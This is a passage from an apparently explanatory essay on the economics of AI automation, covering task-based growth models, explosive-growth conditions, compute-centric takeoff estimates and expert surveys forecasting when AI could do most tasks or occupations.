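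Most of the 682 estimates in the review that Epoch AI used were between 1 and 3, which suggests the opposite, but they concern substitution between skilled and unskilled workers. The two groups can often do the same task, such as serving a customer, so one can replace the other even when the tasks are poor substitutes. The evidence on capital and labour therefore seems more relevant to the task model.

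All of these estimates come from economies in which people did a large part of the work, and σ might be different with 80 percent automation. It could be higher, because very expensive human work would give firms a strong reason to find replacements. For example, most people who listen to string quartets now listen to recordings, which need hardly any extra labour per listener, even though economists often explain the cost disease with a quartet because it needs as many musicians today as it did two centuries ago. But σ could also be lower, because firms would presumably find the easy replacements first, and the remaining work might be the hardest to do without. Jones and Tonetti's examples include helping an elderly patient with dementia through a confused night and rewiring a renovated building, and more of what machines make would be a poor substitute for either.

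### Acemoglu's estimate for small changes

Acemoglu (2025) forecasts a much smaller gain in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*. He also begins with a model of tasks, but then uses a shortcut, Hulten's theorem, under which the gain in GDP or productivity is roughly the fraction of tasks that AI affects multiplied by the average cost saving on those tasks.

He takes both numbers from existing studies. According to Jones and Tonetti, he finds that AI adds less than 0.1 percentage points a year to total factor productivity growth over the next decade. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel disputed some of his empirical choices and arrived at about 0.7 points a year. The two estimates differ at least sevenfold because their inputs differ, so the small result doesn't follow from the theory alone.

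An example with invented numbers shows where the shortcut works. Suppose AI cuts costs by 15 percent on tasks that make up 5 percent of the economy. The shortcut gives a gain of 0.05 × 0.15, or 0.75 percent. Spread over ten years, that is a little under 0.1 points a year, about the size of Acemoglu's estimate. In the task model with σ = 0.5, the cost of producing one unit of output falls to

(0.05 × √0.85 + 0.95)² = 0.992

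of its old level, which means 0.79 percent more output for the same resources. The two answers are almost the same.

Now suppose AI cuts costs by 99 percent on 80 percent of tasks. The shortcut gives 0.8 × 0.99, or 79 percent. In the task model, unit cost falls to

(0.8 × √0.01 + 0.2)² = 0.078

of its old level, so the same resources produce 12.8 times as much.

The shortcut fails here for two reasons. First, a 1 percent fall in costs allows about 1 percent more output, but a 79 percent fall allows 4.8 times as much. Second, firms respond to such a large change by using far more of the cheap tasks, which lowers the cost of output further. The shortcut leaves this out because it treats each task's importance as fixed, which is accurate for small changes but not when most of the economy's work becomes nearly free.

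Acemoglu estimates AI's effect over about a decade if it affects few tasks and saves a modest amount on each. Someone could therefore accept his estimate and still expect output to rise tenfold if machines ever did 80 percent of tasks. Someone who expects a larger effect over the next decade would have to argue that AI will affect more tasks, or save more on each, than the studies he used suggest. Those studies are a weak guide to later systems, because AI has improved a great deal since he first circulated the paper in 2024.

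### Why the automated share is not the share of jobs

Nilsson's 80 percent does not correspond to β = 0.8 in these formulas, because it is a share of jobs, while β is a share of tasks much smaller than most of those in O\*NET. Korinek and Suh give the example of economists, for whom O\*NET lists teaching theories and methods as one task. In their model that would be many tasks, including preparing slides, answering questions and noticing from students' faces that they are lost. AI could do most of these small tasks without being able to do the whole O\*NET task, let alone the economist's job.

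The ceilings of 5 and 25 are also measured against an economy with no machines, whereas Nilsson asked about jobs that people still do. Jones and Tonetti had ChatGPT list tasks and judge which ones machines had taken over by each decade. By this count, which they call a "heroic measurement", machines did about a third of the tasks in American private business in 1950. Machines then took over an average of 1.7 percent of the remaining tasks each year, which implies that β was already around 80 percent by 2023.

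If β is now 0.8 and AI takes over 80 percent of the tasks that people still do, β rises to 0.96. The ceiling on output still rises by a factor of 5 with fixed proportions and 25 with σ = 0.5, because that factor depends only on the fraction of human tasks that remains. Output could grow by more than that because it is now below its current ceiling. If labour earns two-thirds of income and σ is 0.5, output is two-thirds of the current ceiling, so unlimited machines could eventually raise output 37.5-fold.

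The model also assumes that, whenever machines are plentiful, firms use them for every task they can do. Korinek and Suh allow for exceptions, such as priests and judges, whose work society may reserve for people even if machines could do it. A prediction of output should count those tasks as human, although a test of ability might count them as tasks AI can do. If people invented new work that only they could do, β would fall even though machines could do as much as before. *GATE* (2025), Epoch AI's model of AI and economic growth, uses a fixed set of tasks, and its documentation lists the possibility of new ones as a limitation.

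Finally, β is a share of tasks, so the same β can go with very different shares of jobs. Consider two economies, each with ten equally large occupations. In the first, AI can do 80 percent of the work in every occupation. In the second, it can do all the work in eight of them and none in the other two. β is 0.8 in both, but AI can do whole jobs only in the second.

Output probably differs too, because the formulas assume that workers move to the remaining tasks. In the first economy, they can do this without changing jobs, by spending all their time on the fifth of their work that AI can't do. In the second, eight workers in ten have to enter a new occupation. If the two remaining occupations are nursing and plumbing, that means years of training, and some people will never manage it. GATE considers two extreme cases, in which displaced workers either all move to the remaining tasks or all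 leave the labour force. With ten units of machine services for each original worker and σ = 0.5, output is 9.6 times its original level if the displaced workers all move and 3.8 times if they all leave. The economy that meets Nilsson's benchmark could therefore easily produce less than the one in which AI can't do a single whole job.

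## When automation speeds up growth itself

Those multiples of output leave out how long the economy takes to reach them. A tenfold rise over ten years would mean growth of 26 percent a year. Charles Jones writes in *AI and Our Economic Future* that the United States has grown roughly 2 percent a year for 150 years. AI comparable to the industrial revolution would have to raise the growth rate, so it matters whether growth speeds up once machines do a certain share of jobs.

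### Machines that pay for more machines

Automation can raise growth through investment alone. People save part of what the economy produces and spend it on machines. The more tasks machines can do, the more output an extra machine adds, and the more there is to invest the next year. At σ = 1, economists write production as

*Y* = *A* *K*^β *L*^(1 − β),

where *A* is the level of technology. In the long run, machines and output grow at the same rate. If technology improves by *g* a year and the population is constant, output grows by *g* plus β times its own growth rate, which works out at

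*g*/(1 − β).

If technology improves by 1 percent a year, output per person grows by 1.5 percent at β = one-third, 5 percent at 0.8, 10 percent at 0.9 and 100 percent at 0.99. The growth rate rises more and more steeply as β increases, with no abrupt change at 0.8.

These are long-run rates, and the economy could take generations to reach them. Suppose β rose from one-third to 0.8 without any immediate effect on output, people kept saving the same share of income, and machines wore out at 5 percent a year. Growth would be 2.2 percent at first, 2.9 percent after 20 years and 3.7 percent after 50. If the change instead doubled output at once, investment would double too, so growth would start at 7.4 percent and then fall towards 5 percent.

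These results depend on σ being 1. At σ = 0.5, with β fixed at 0.8, the cost disease sets in as the number of machines grows, and growth per person falls back to 1 percent. Growth stays above that only if firms keep automating new tasks.

Aghion, Jones and Jones model an economy in which machines take over a constant fraction θ of the remaining human tasks every year. If investment keeps up and there is no other technical progress, output eventually grows at θ/(1 − σ). At σ = 0.5, taking over 1 percent of the remaining tasks each year gives 2 percent growth. Going from 80 to 80.2 percent automation therefore raises the ceiling on output by the same percentage as going from 0 to 1 percent, or from 99 to 99.01. In their simulation with these features, growth holds steady at about 2 percent while the automated share approaches 100 percent, and people still earn around two-thirds of income.

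Jones and Tonetti's rough count fits this pattern. At their σ of 0.3, automating 1.7 percent of the remaining tasks a year implies growth of 2.4 percent. So an economy could pass 80 percent automation, and later 99 percent, without unusual growth. Growth of 10 percent at σ = 0.5 would require machines to take over 5 percent of the remaining tasks every year.

Things change if machines can do every task in production. Output is then simply *AK*, because machines can build more machines without waiting for people, and its growth rate is

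*g* + *sA* − δ,

where *s* is the share of output that people invest and δ is the rate at which machines wear out. Suppose people invest a quarter of output, each unit of machinery yields 0.4 units of output a year, and δ is 5 percent. Growth is then 6 percent when technology improves by 1 percent a year. The yield doubles after about 70 years, which brings growth to 16 percent. Growth rises without limit in this case, but slowly, because the pace of invention hasn't changed.

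### When machines also do the research

The pace of invention could change if machines took over research as well. Let *p* be the share of production tasks that machines do and *r* the share of research tasks. Aghion and colleagues use a model in which σ is 1 in both activities:

*Y* = *A*^η *K*^*p* *L*^(1 − *p*)

new ideas per year = *K*^*r* *S*^λ *A*^φ

Here *A* is the stock of ideas, η is how strongly ideas raise output, and *S* is the number of researchers, whose effect depends on λ. Earlier discoveries make new ones easier to find if the exponent φ is positive and harder to find if it is negative, perhaps because researchers have already made the easy discoveries.

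The two equations feed each other. A 1 percent rise in the stock of ideas eventually raises output, and with it the stock of machines, by η/(1 − *p*) percent. A 1 percent rise in the stock of machines eventually raises the stock of ideas by *r*/(1 − φ) percent. If the product of these two effects is above 1, each round of the loop is bigger than the last, and growth speeds up without limit:

η/(1 − *p*) × *r*/(1 − φ) > 1.

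In the paper's notation, the condition is σ/(1 − α) · β/(1 − φ) > 1, where σ is the exponent on ideas, not the elasticity of substitution, and α and β are the automated shares of production and research. In a note on the online copy, Jones says that one step of the published proof is wrong and points to a correct proof by the economist Philip Trammell, so the condition still holds.

Taken literally, the condition means that output becomes infinite on a finite date. Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, call this physically impossible but still expect that growth could accelerate strongly. A sensible reading is that growth would keep speeding up until some limit outside the model stopped it.

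The condition gives a threshold for automation if we know φ. Suppose η is 1 and machines do the same share of tasks in production as in research. The quantity 1 − φ is the percentage by which research effort must grow each year to keep ideas growing at 1 percent a year. The last column below assumes that machines already do a third of the tasks in both.

| Growth in research effort needed for 1% growth in ideas | Threshold, as a share of all tasks | Threshold, as a share of the tasks people now do |
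|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 33% | 0% |
| 1% | 50% | 25% |
| 2% | 67% | 50% |
| 3.1% | 76% | 63% |
| 4% | 80% | 70% |

We can probably rule out the top row, because growth would already be close to exploding. The 3.1 comes from a 2020 study by the economist Nicholas Bloom and co-authors, and *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) adopts it. With that estimate, growth would take off when machines did 76 percent of all tasks, which is close to 80. But the estimate is uncertain, and a moderately different one would change the threshold a lot.

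On that estimate, automating research alone would not be enough for growth to take off. If machines did all research but only a third of production, the product of the two effects would be 1.5/3.1, or 0.48. Growth would take off only if machines also did 68 percent of production tasks.

The threshold exists only at σ = 1. If σ is below 1, Aghion and colleagues show that growth can't explode in a partly automated economy, because the work people still do limits it. If σ is above 1, growth explodes under fairly general conditions even without automation, because an economy can accumulate machines instead of relying on researchers. They give this as one reason for treating σ below 1 as the natural case.

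### A burst of growth without an explosion

A partly automated economy with σ below 1 could still grow very fast for a while. Suppose machines do 80 percent of research tasks in unlimited amounts, and all researchers move to the remaining 20 percent. If research requires tasks in fixed proportions, it speeds up fivefold. If technology was improving by 1 percent a year and 1 − φ is 3.1, its growth rate jumps to 5 percent. The rate then falls to 2.4 percent after ten years and 1.8 percent after twenty, because ideas get harder to find. Eventually, technology returns to its old growth rate, at a level 68 percent higher than it would have reached without the automation.

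At σ = 0.5, research speeds up 25-fold. Technology then improves by 25 percent a year at first, slowing to 3.4 percent after ten years, when it is about 90 percent above its old path. A gain that large within a decade might well count as transformative, even though growth later returns to normal. Automating 80 percent of research could therefore have a large effect even without a growth explosion.

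### Why a small share of jobs might be enough

These calculations treat research as a single activity, but AI can automate some fields more easily than others, and progress in one field can speed up another. Better software can help engineers design chips, and better chips make software research faster. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models a network of research sectors connected in this way. In a second feedback loop, higher economic output pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive if the two loops together outweigh the rising difficulty of finding ideas.

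In a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress, full automation of software research and 5 percent automation in other sectors lead to a singularity (growth without limit) within six years. Software researchers are a tiny part of the workforce, so the share of jobs automated at the start of those six years would be far below 80 percent. The result depends on how strongly software progress carries over to other fields and how fast automation spreads after the start. Davidson and colleagues find that bottlenecks don't overturn the result if automation advances quickly enough.

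Economists have not settled how strong these loops are. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) leaves it to later research to estimate from data the condition for self-sustaining acceleration, with economic feedback included.

An explosion in software ability might also have limited effects on the rest of the economy. Aghion and colleagues consider AI that improves itself at cognitive tasks until its intelligence is unlimited. If physical tasks are essential, the direct increase in output is only modest. Growth becomes explosive only if the AI can also invent ways to make physical work ever more productive. If a physical limit stops those improvements, output stops accelerating too.

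### Models in which computing power drives automation

The models described so far take the automated share as given or let it rise at a chosen rate. Other models derive it from the price or quantity of computing power, which makes dates easier to estimate because computing power is measurable.

Robin Hanson's *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence* (2001) is an early example. A commenter on Nilsson's interview connected it with the 80 percent test. Hanson starts with computers that are expensive and do only the few jobs at which they have the greatest advantage over people. As they get cheaper, they take over more jobs. Wages rise at first, because cheap computers make the remaining workers more productive. But once computers do most jobs, wages can fall as fast as computer prices, while economic growth rises by a factor of ten or more.

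Growth speeds up because machine workers can be manufactured much faster than the human population can grow. Hanson held the pace of technical progress fixed, so his result doesn't depend on machines doing research, but it does require computer prices to keep falling quickly and machines to become good substitutes for people in most jobs. Wages start to fall when the effect of replacing workers outweighs the effect of helping them, which depends on prices as well as on the share of jobs machines can do.

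Tom Davidson's *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (2023), written for Open Philanthropy, estimates how long AI takeoff will take. He defines takeoff as the period from AI that could readily do 20 percent of cognitive tasks, weighted by economic value, to AI that could do all of them. His median estimate was about three years. His model's inputs are spending on AI, the rates at which chips and algorithms improve, and the computing power needed to train AI at each level. In the model, as AI takes over more tasks, it raises investment and speeds up research on chips and algorithms.

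How long takeoff lasts depends largely on the gap between the two training requirements. Suppose that AI able to do everything takes 10,000 times as much effective computing power (computing power adjusted for better algorithms) as AI able to do 20 percent. If effective computing power grows tenfold a year, AI takes four years to go from 20 percent to everything, passing 80 percent on the way. If automated research raises that growth to thirtyfold a year, takeoff lasts 2.7 years. A gap of only 100 times would halve both figures, and nobody has measured the gap.

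Epoch AI's *GATE* adds a model of the economy, including decisions about how much to invest. It starts with machines doing 10 percent of tasks. The computing power used to train and run AI then determines how many tasks AI can do and how much digital labour is available for each. The extra output pays for more chips, data centres and research. The model produces a path for investment, automation and output rather than a single date.

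In *GATE*, a planner chooses investment for the benefit of the whole economy and, in the basic version, knows in advance how much automation it will produce, which real investors don't know. An optional version lets investors start out uncertain and learn from results, and this uncertainty could lower investment and slow automation. The model also includes delays in building new capacity and limits on energy, but it leaves out shortages of training data and any technical progress unrelated to AI. The assumed relation between computing power and automated tasks matters most, because it determines whether another tenfold increase in computing power automates an additional 2 percent of tasks or 20 percent.

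### How difficult the remaining tasks are

Korinek and Suh centre their analysis on that relation. They rank very small tasks by complexity, preferably measured by how much computation a machine needs to do them. In their model, AI can do every task below a certain level of complexity, and that level rises exponentially. Growth and wages then depend on how many tasks lie at each level.

Task complexity may have a long tail, with some tasks always too complex for machines. Suppose each doubling of the complexity AI can handle lets it automate a tenth of the remaining tasks. Going from 80 to 90 percent automation then takes about 6.6 doublings, going from 90 to 95 takes another 6.6, and full automation never arrives. In Korinek and Suh's business-as-usual scenario, which has such a tail, output and wages rise forever at about the pace of the past century.

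The other possibility is that human tasks have a maximum complexity, which is plausible because the brain has a limited capacity for computation. In that case, full automation arrives on a definite date. Korinek and Suh simulate it arriving in 20 years and in 5 years. They report growth about ten times as fast as under business as usual, especially with the five-year date, and a collapse in wages as full automation approaches. In another scenario, AI quickly takes over many tasks but a long tail of hard ones remains. Wages collapse there too, but recover once people have built enough machines to make labour scarce again.

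An economist who knew only that machines did 80 percent of tasks could not tell which of these futures lay ahead. Knowing whether the next few improvements in AI automated a shrinking or a growing share of the remaining tasks would help more.

Korinek and Suh's framework doesn't include new kinds of task that could keep people ahead of automation. They accept that new occupations appear, but regard the work as new combinations of old elementary tasks. Prompt engineering, for example, consists of deciding what you want, writing a request, reading the result and deciding whether to try again. If they are right, new occupations won't by themselves delay full automation.

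### Weak links

The main argument against rapid acceleration is that weak links will hold back research as well as production. Charles Jones points out that people now have 100 million times as many transistors on their desks as in the 1970s but are nowhere near 100 million times as productive. He still considers an acceleration distinctly possible.

Aghion and colleagues similarly compare computing speed, which rose by a factor of about 10^11 after the Second World War, with power plants, which became only modestly more efficient and face thermodynamic limits. If generating power is essential and hard to improve, it limits growth no matter how capable the machines become. This objection applies even at 100 percent automation, because a machine that does a task as well as a person may never do it a thousand times better.

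They also doubt that automated researchers would keep finding ideas at an accelerating rate. AI may be better at finding ideas, but it wouldn't increase the number there are to find. However, ideas are hard to find partly because people have to learn more and more before they can add anything to a field, and AI might take in far more of what is already known. If so, the estimate of 3.1 from the human record would be too high for AI, and the thresholds in the table would be lower. Very rapid invention could also discourage research that still needs people, since each discovery would be obsolete before anyone had profited from it.

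Benjamin Jones (2025) argues that AI's effect on a research field depends on three things: the share of research tasks AI performs, how productive it is at them, and how strongly the other tasks hold back progress. Drug development might therefore gain much less than software design from the same share of tasks done by AI, if trials on patients still take years.

The transistor comparison is weaker evidence than it seems. For most of those fifty years, computers got faster at a limited set of tasks, whereas Jones and Tonetti attribute most productivity growth to machines taking over new tasks. The history of computing therefore supports the idea that some tasks are weak links, but it doesn't show that AI will be unable to do those tasks.

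### Work that growth does not need

Another reply concerns the kind of work that remains. In *We Won't Be Missed* (2025), Pascual Restrepo separates bottleneck work, which is needed for growth to continue, from supplementary work, which isn't. Generating electricity is plausibly bottleneck work, while performing live theatre is plausibly supplementary. Restrepo assumes that AI can do all valuable work given enough computing power. Under that assumption, the economy automates all bottleneck work as computing power expands, but may leave some supplementary work to people.

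Output then grows with the supply of computing power. Wages approach the cost of the computing power that could do the same work, and labour's share of income falls towards zero. People might still hold many jobs, since there would be no need to automate work that wasn't limiting growth. The economy could therefore grow at full speed with machines doing 80 percent of jobs, but only if the other 20 percent were all supplementary, with no bottlenecks among them.

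Restrepo assumes AI can do everything, so his argument doesn't answer someone who thinks tasks that no machine can do will limit growth. It does answer the claim that any work people still do must be holding growth back. Nobody has yet sorted occupations into those that would hold growth back and those that wouldn't, and it would be hard to do in advance. Before 2020, for example, few people would have thought of meat packing as a bottleneck.

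Growiec and Prettner likewise put the threshold at the automation of all essential tasks in production and research. Machines and people complement each other until that point and compete afterwards. Growth could then rise towards the rate at which computing power accumulates, historically 20 to 30 percent a year. Growiec and Prettner assume that enough investment can overcome shortages of energy and supporting equipment. Someone who thinks weak links limit growth would dispute this.

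### Three scenarios for 2030

In their paper for the Anthropic Institute, Korinek and colleagues look at a much shorter period. They divide American workers into cognitive occupations, which employ 62 percent of them, and all others, which AI doesn't directly affect. Each scenario specifies how many tasks AI affects, how widely people use it for those tasks, how much it saves each time, and how much of the work it takes over outright. They use the model to calculate output, wages and unemployment, with the elasticity σ set at 0.5.

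| | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of tasks AI affects | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Share of that work actually done with AI | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Share of all work done with AI | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| GDP compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32% |

The shares refer to the work people did in 2024. In the extreme scenario, GDP is growing by 15 percent a year by 2030, although people still do most of the work. Wages are 11.5 percent lower in cognitive occupations and 34 percent higher in other occupations than they would have been without AI. Nearly one in five cognitive workers is unemployed.

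Growth is this fast because the share of work done with AI rises so quickly, from about 1.4 percent in mid-2026 to 30 percent at the start of 2030. Faster invention contributes very little. By 2030 the stock of ideas is only 0.6 percent larger than it would have been without AI, because research still depends on physical tasks and ideas take decades to build up. If AI stopped spreading at 30 percent, growth would slow again once investment and employment adjusted.

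Anton Korinek co-wrote both these scenarios and the simulation that reaches a singularity within six years. The two results are compatible because the scenarios leave out any effect that research has on automation. Korinek and colleagues acknowledge that their model therefore can't produce a singularity, and they say its effects on innovation are probably a lower bound. The scenarios also leave out rapid progress in robotics, which is largely why they stop at 2030.

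The scenarios are not forecasts, and Korinek and colleagues attach no probabilities to them. They also surveyed 10,980 American adults, whose median answers were close to the substantial scenario. The model shows what would follow if those answers about AI were right, but it does not test whether they are.

### Whether 80 percent is special in any of these models

None of these models has a built-in threshold at 80 percent. The closest is in the model with σ = 1 and automated research, where growth takes off at 76 percent of all tasks if ideas are as hard to find as Bloom and his co-authors estimated. But Nilsson's 80 percent refers to work that people still do. If machines already do a third of tasks, 76 percent of all tasks is 63 percent of the human ones, so growth would take off well before AI could do 80 percent of what people do now. The evidence also favours a σ below 1, in which case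 this threshold does not exist and growth without limit requires machines to do every essential task.

An economy could therefore grow at 15 percent a year with AI doing 30 percent of the work, if that share was rising fast enough, or at 2 percent with machines doing 99 percent of it. To predict the growth rate from a job-share benchmark, a forecaster would also need to know how quickly the human share was shrinking, whether AI had taken over research, and whether any of the jobs still done by people were essential to growth.

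## Forecasts of when a given share will be reached

Growth models can show what would follow if AI did 80 percent of jobs, but not when AI will reach that share. People mostly rely on surveys of AI researchers for dates. The survey questions are about AI doing most professions, half of all paid tasks or every occupation, and hardly any are about 80 percent of jobs. The answers can depend more on the wording of the question than on the share.

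### Most professions

In a poll in 2012 and 2013, Müller and Bostrom asked when a machine would be able to carry out most human professions. Only 29 of their 170 respondents were among the 100 most cited authors in AI. The largest group, 72 people, had attended a conference on artificial general intelligence. People who choose to work on general intelligence probably expect it sooner than their colleagues do. According to Walsh, 64 percent of the invited attendees replied, compared with 31 percent of everyone invited.

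Walsh put the same question in early 2017 to 200 authors from AI conferences, 101 robotics experts and 548 readers of The Conversation, a news website written by academics. The median answers were:

| Group | 10% chance | 50% chance | 90% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Müller and Bostrom's respondents | 2022 | 2040 | 2075 |
| AI experts, 2017 | 2035 | 2061 | 2109 |
| Robotics experts, 2017 | 2033 | 2065 | 2118 |
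| Website readers, 2017 | 2026 | 2039 | 2060 |

Walsh concluded that society may have more time to prepare than the public fears, but the readers he surveyed were not a representative sample of the public. Eighty-five percent had a degree, and they had come to the survey from an article about an AI program beating top poker players. The experts' latest dates, 2109 and 2118, are also uncertain because the last year on the form was 2100, and the dates depend on how Walsh treated the two remaining options, "after 2100" and "never". People who expected the milestone later also marked fewer of the 70 occupations as at risk, so the answers were at least consistent with each other.

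### Half, 90 and 99 percent of paid tasks

Gruetzemacher and colleagues named specific shares in their 2018 survey at three AI conferences, which 164 of the 406 people invited completed. They first asked what share of paid tasks AI could feasibly do. The median answer was 21.5 percent for 2018, 40 percent for 2023 and 60 percent for 2028. They then asked how long it would take for AI systems, collectively, to reach a given share. Added to 2018, the median answers give these dates:

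| Share of paid tasks | 10% chance | 50% chance | 90% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2023 | 2028 | 2047 |
| 90% | 2028 | 2043 | 2068 |
| 99% | 2043 | 2068 | 2117 |

Linear interpolation between the median dates for 50 and 90 percent of tasks gives a median of about 2039 for 80 percent. That is 11 years before Nilsson's median, but Nilsson's is for jobs rather than tasks.

Individual forecasts also varied widely around the medians. Estimates for the first question ranged from 0 to 100 percent, and Gruetzemacher and colleagues warn that they have "minimal value for quantitative forecasting". A few people gave such distant dates that the mean wait for 90 percent of tasks was 65 years, compared with a median of 25. Other things equal, people at the conference devoted to human-level AI expected AI to reach 90 and 99 percent of tasks in about half as many years as the other respondents did.

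Many respondents were probably overconfident. The survey included four warm-up questions about events in the following few years, such as whether highly automated cars would be available by the end of 2019. Of the 157 experts, 41 gave a probability of exactly 0 or 100 percent to at least one of these events.

### Whether AI could do 40 percent of paid tasks by 2023

The five-year forecast was for the summer of 2023. Nobody measured the share at the time, so the forecast can only be checked against later tests. In the broadest of these, by Mertens and colleagues, models from the spring of 2024 gave usable answers about 60 percent of the time. If AI succeeded at that rate on the 62.6 percent of O\*NET's tasks that passed the study's screen, and on none of the others, it could do about 38 percent of all O\*NET tasks. That is close to the forecast share, but about a year late.

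However, this count favors AI, because the study tested only the text part of each task and "usable" was its lowest standard. Across all the models, AI did as well as an average worker about 50 percent of the time, which gives 31 percent of the list.

Other choices would raise the score. The 2018 forecast required AI to match only "a typical human", who would do most paid tasks worse than the people who now do them. It also covered robots and every other kind of AI, but the later study tested only language models.

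The 40 percent figure was probably too high for 2023 if AI has to match the people who do the work, but it may have been about right if AI has to match the typical human. The evidence cannot show whether the figure was right, because any one of these choices changes the result by more than the gap in question. The starting figure of 21.5 percent is just as uncertain, because nobody had measured it either.

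The ten-year forecast of 60 percent is for 2028. By the generous count, models from the summer of 2025 could do about 44 percent of the tasks on the list. To reach 60 percent with text alone, AI would have to succeed on 96 percent of the tasks that passed the screen, which is near the top of the range the MIT study projects for 2030. Otherwise, it would also have to do tasks the screen left out.

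### Every task and every occupation

AI Impacts has been asking researchers about the 100 percent benchmark since 2016. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues) reports an October 2023 survey of 2,778 people who had published at six leading AI venues. Each respondent was randomly assigned a question about either every task (HLMI) or every occupation (FAOL). Both questions included an instruction to consider feasibility, not adoption.

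The 1,714 people who answered about tasks gave a 10 percent chance that machines could do every task by 2027 and a 50 percent chance by 2047. The 774 who answered about occupations gave a 10 percent chance that machines could do every occupation by 2037 and a 50 percent chance by 2116. Taken literally, these answers are inconsistent, because a machine that could do every task could do every occupation.

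The same gap appears in every round of the survey. The first three pairs of dates come from *High-level machine intelligence and full automation of labor*, a blog post by a former AI Impacts employee, and the fourth comes from Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report on the latest round.

| Survey | Even odds for every task | Even odds for every occupation | Gap in years |
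|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 |
| December 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 |

AI Impacts published the latest survey round in September 2026, 21 months after collecting the answers. It wrote to 19,874 addresses and kept 1,580 respondents after excluding people it had invited by mistake. Portfolio adds that the sample probably has too few researchers from the leading AI companies, which publish less and less at the venues AI Impacts used to find respondents. If those researchers expect faster progress than academics do, both dates are later than they would be if the sample included more of them.

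The dates for occupations are much less reliable than they look. Grace and colleagues got 2116 by fitting a curve to each person's three answers and averaging the curves, so no respondent had to name that year. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, examined the original answers. Half the respondents had estimated how many years it would take to reach a given probability. Their median for a 50 percent chance was 20 years for every task and 70 for every occupation. The other half had estimated the probability within a fixed number of years. Their median was 50 percent for every task within 40 years, but only 10 percent for every occupation within 50.

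The gap is therefore present before anyone fits a curve. But the second group never considered a date later than 2073, so the survey's 22nd-century results for them are extrapolations. Adamczewski also found opinion on occupations sharply split. For 2080 and 2100, many people gave a probability near zero and many others gave one near 100 percent, so a date for "even odds" reflects the views of few of them.

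Adamczewski prefers to combine the answers to the task and occupation questions, which gives a 20 percent chance by 2048, 50 percent by 2073 and 80 percent by 2103. This is reasonable if both groups of respondents had the same event in mind, but otherwise 2073 isn't a forecast of any particular event. He also found that people report the task dates far more often than the occupation dates, so most readers have seen only the earlier dates.

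### Explanations for the gap

Grace and colleagues write that they don't know what causes the gap, but they note that only the question about tasks included an instruction to assume that science continues without major disruption. This difference would explain the gap only if researchers expected a catastrophe to hold AI back for decades and most of them noticed that the instruction was missing. The former AI Impacts employee doubts that they read that closely.

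An earlier version of the paper, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), adds two more possibilities. One is that respondents took "full automation of labor" to mean that employers actually replace everyone, despite the instruction about feasibility. They would then be predicting that firms will keep hiring people for more than half a century to do work that machines do better and more cheaply. That might happen in some jobs, but it is a strange forecast for a whole economy.

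Other answers in the same survey count against the other possible explanation, that respondents thought of tasks as mental and occupations as partly physical, and added the extra decades for robots. Respondents expected AI to be able to install the wiring in a new house within 17 years. Stronger evidence comes from the researchers who dated full automation, who also had to name an occupation that would be among the last to be automated. The most common choices were in computing and mathematics (91 answers), followed by science (77), healthcare practitioners (56), management (49) and the arts, media and sport (39). Of these, only healthcare involves much manual work. If the researchers had been waiting for robots, plumbers and roofers would probably have been near the top. They may have found it hardest to imagine a machine doing their own kind of work, which is where Anthropic has since observed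 the most use of AI.

The examples that came before each question seem a better explanation. People in the occupation group first gave dates for truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then thought of a job that would be especially hard to automate. People in the task group had usually just considered four tasks from a list of 39, nearly all of which researchers expected AI to do within ten years. Each group may have treated its examples as typical of the whole. The word "task" might also suggest something short and well specified, whereas an occupation includes vague responsibilities that nobody would write down as a task. The former AI Impacts employee also guesses that the difference comes from what people imagine a task to be, and suggests checking whether respondents who got harder examples gave later dates for all tasks.

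A commenter on the post suggests instead that respondents may give later dates for automating every occupation because they resist the idea of AI running the world, which is what automating the work of chief executives and politicians would amount to. This theory would be hard to test, and it doesn't explain why "every task" provokes less resistance.

Some of the gap may be plain inconsistency. Respondents who gave a number of years put even odds of HLMI 17 years away, and those who gave probabilities for fixed years put it 34 years away, with the milestone itself unchanged. The combined forecast for every task was 24 years, yet the forecast for one particular task, solving a famous open problem in mathematics, was 27. (Mostly different people answered the two questions, and some such problems may be beyond human ability too.)

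### What the gap means for a question about 80 percent

Forecasts for 100 percent of tasks and 100 percent of jobs should be the same, so a gap of 56 to 104 years shows how much the wording can change an answer. At 80 percent, there is also a real difference between tasks and jobs. Answers to a survey about 80 percent of jobs would reflect both the wording and this real difference, with no way to tell how much of the delay came from each.

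This evidence suggests that thinking about jobs rather than tasks would have tended to make Nilsson's dates later. A better survey would ask the same people both questions, after showing them the same examples. A respondent who predicted full automation of occupations 70 years after full automation of tasks would then have to explain or correct the difference.

### Forecasts from 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel regularly surveys AI experts, members of the public and "superforecasters", who have an unusually good record of predicting events. The spring 2026 round, described in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), defines AGI as a commercially available system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90 percent of the useful non-physical tasks. The system is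 compared with human performance in 2025 and may cost at most five times as much as the human labour.

This is the most careful of the survey definitions because it specifies the standard, the price, the reference year and how much of an occupation AI must cover. Like FAOL, it needs no weights, but a single occupation that AI can't do well enough could keep it from being met indefinitely. It also excludes physical work.

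The median expert saw an 80 percent chance that most panelists will agree, before 2100, that such a system exists. Assuming that they do, the median year was 2050, with a 25 percent chance by 2039 and 75 percent by 2065. Superforecasters gave the same 80 percent and a median of 2047. Because these dates assume agreement before 2100, the overall chance by 2050 is lower than 50 percent. If we combine the experts' medians, it is 0.8 × 0.5, or 40 percent. The overall chance reaches 50 percent when the conditional chance reaches 62.5 percent, which happens in about 2057 if we draw a straight line between the 2050 and 2065 figures.

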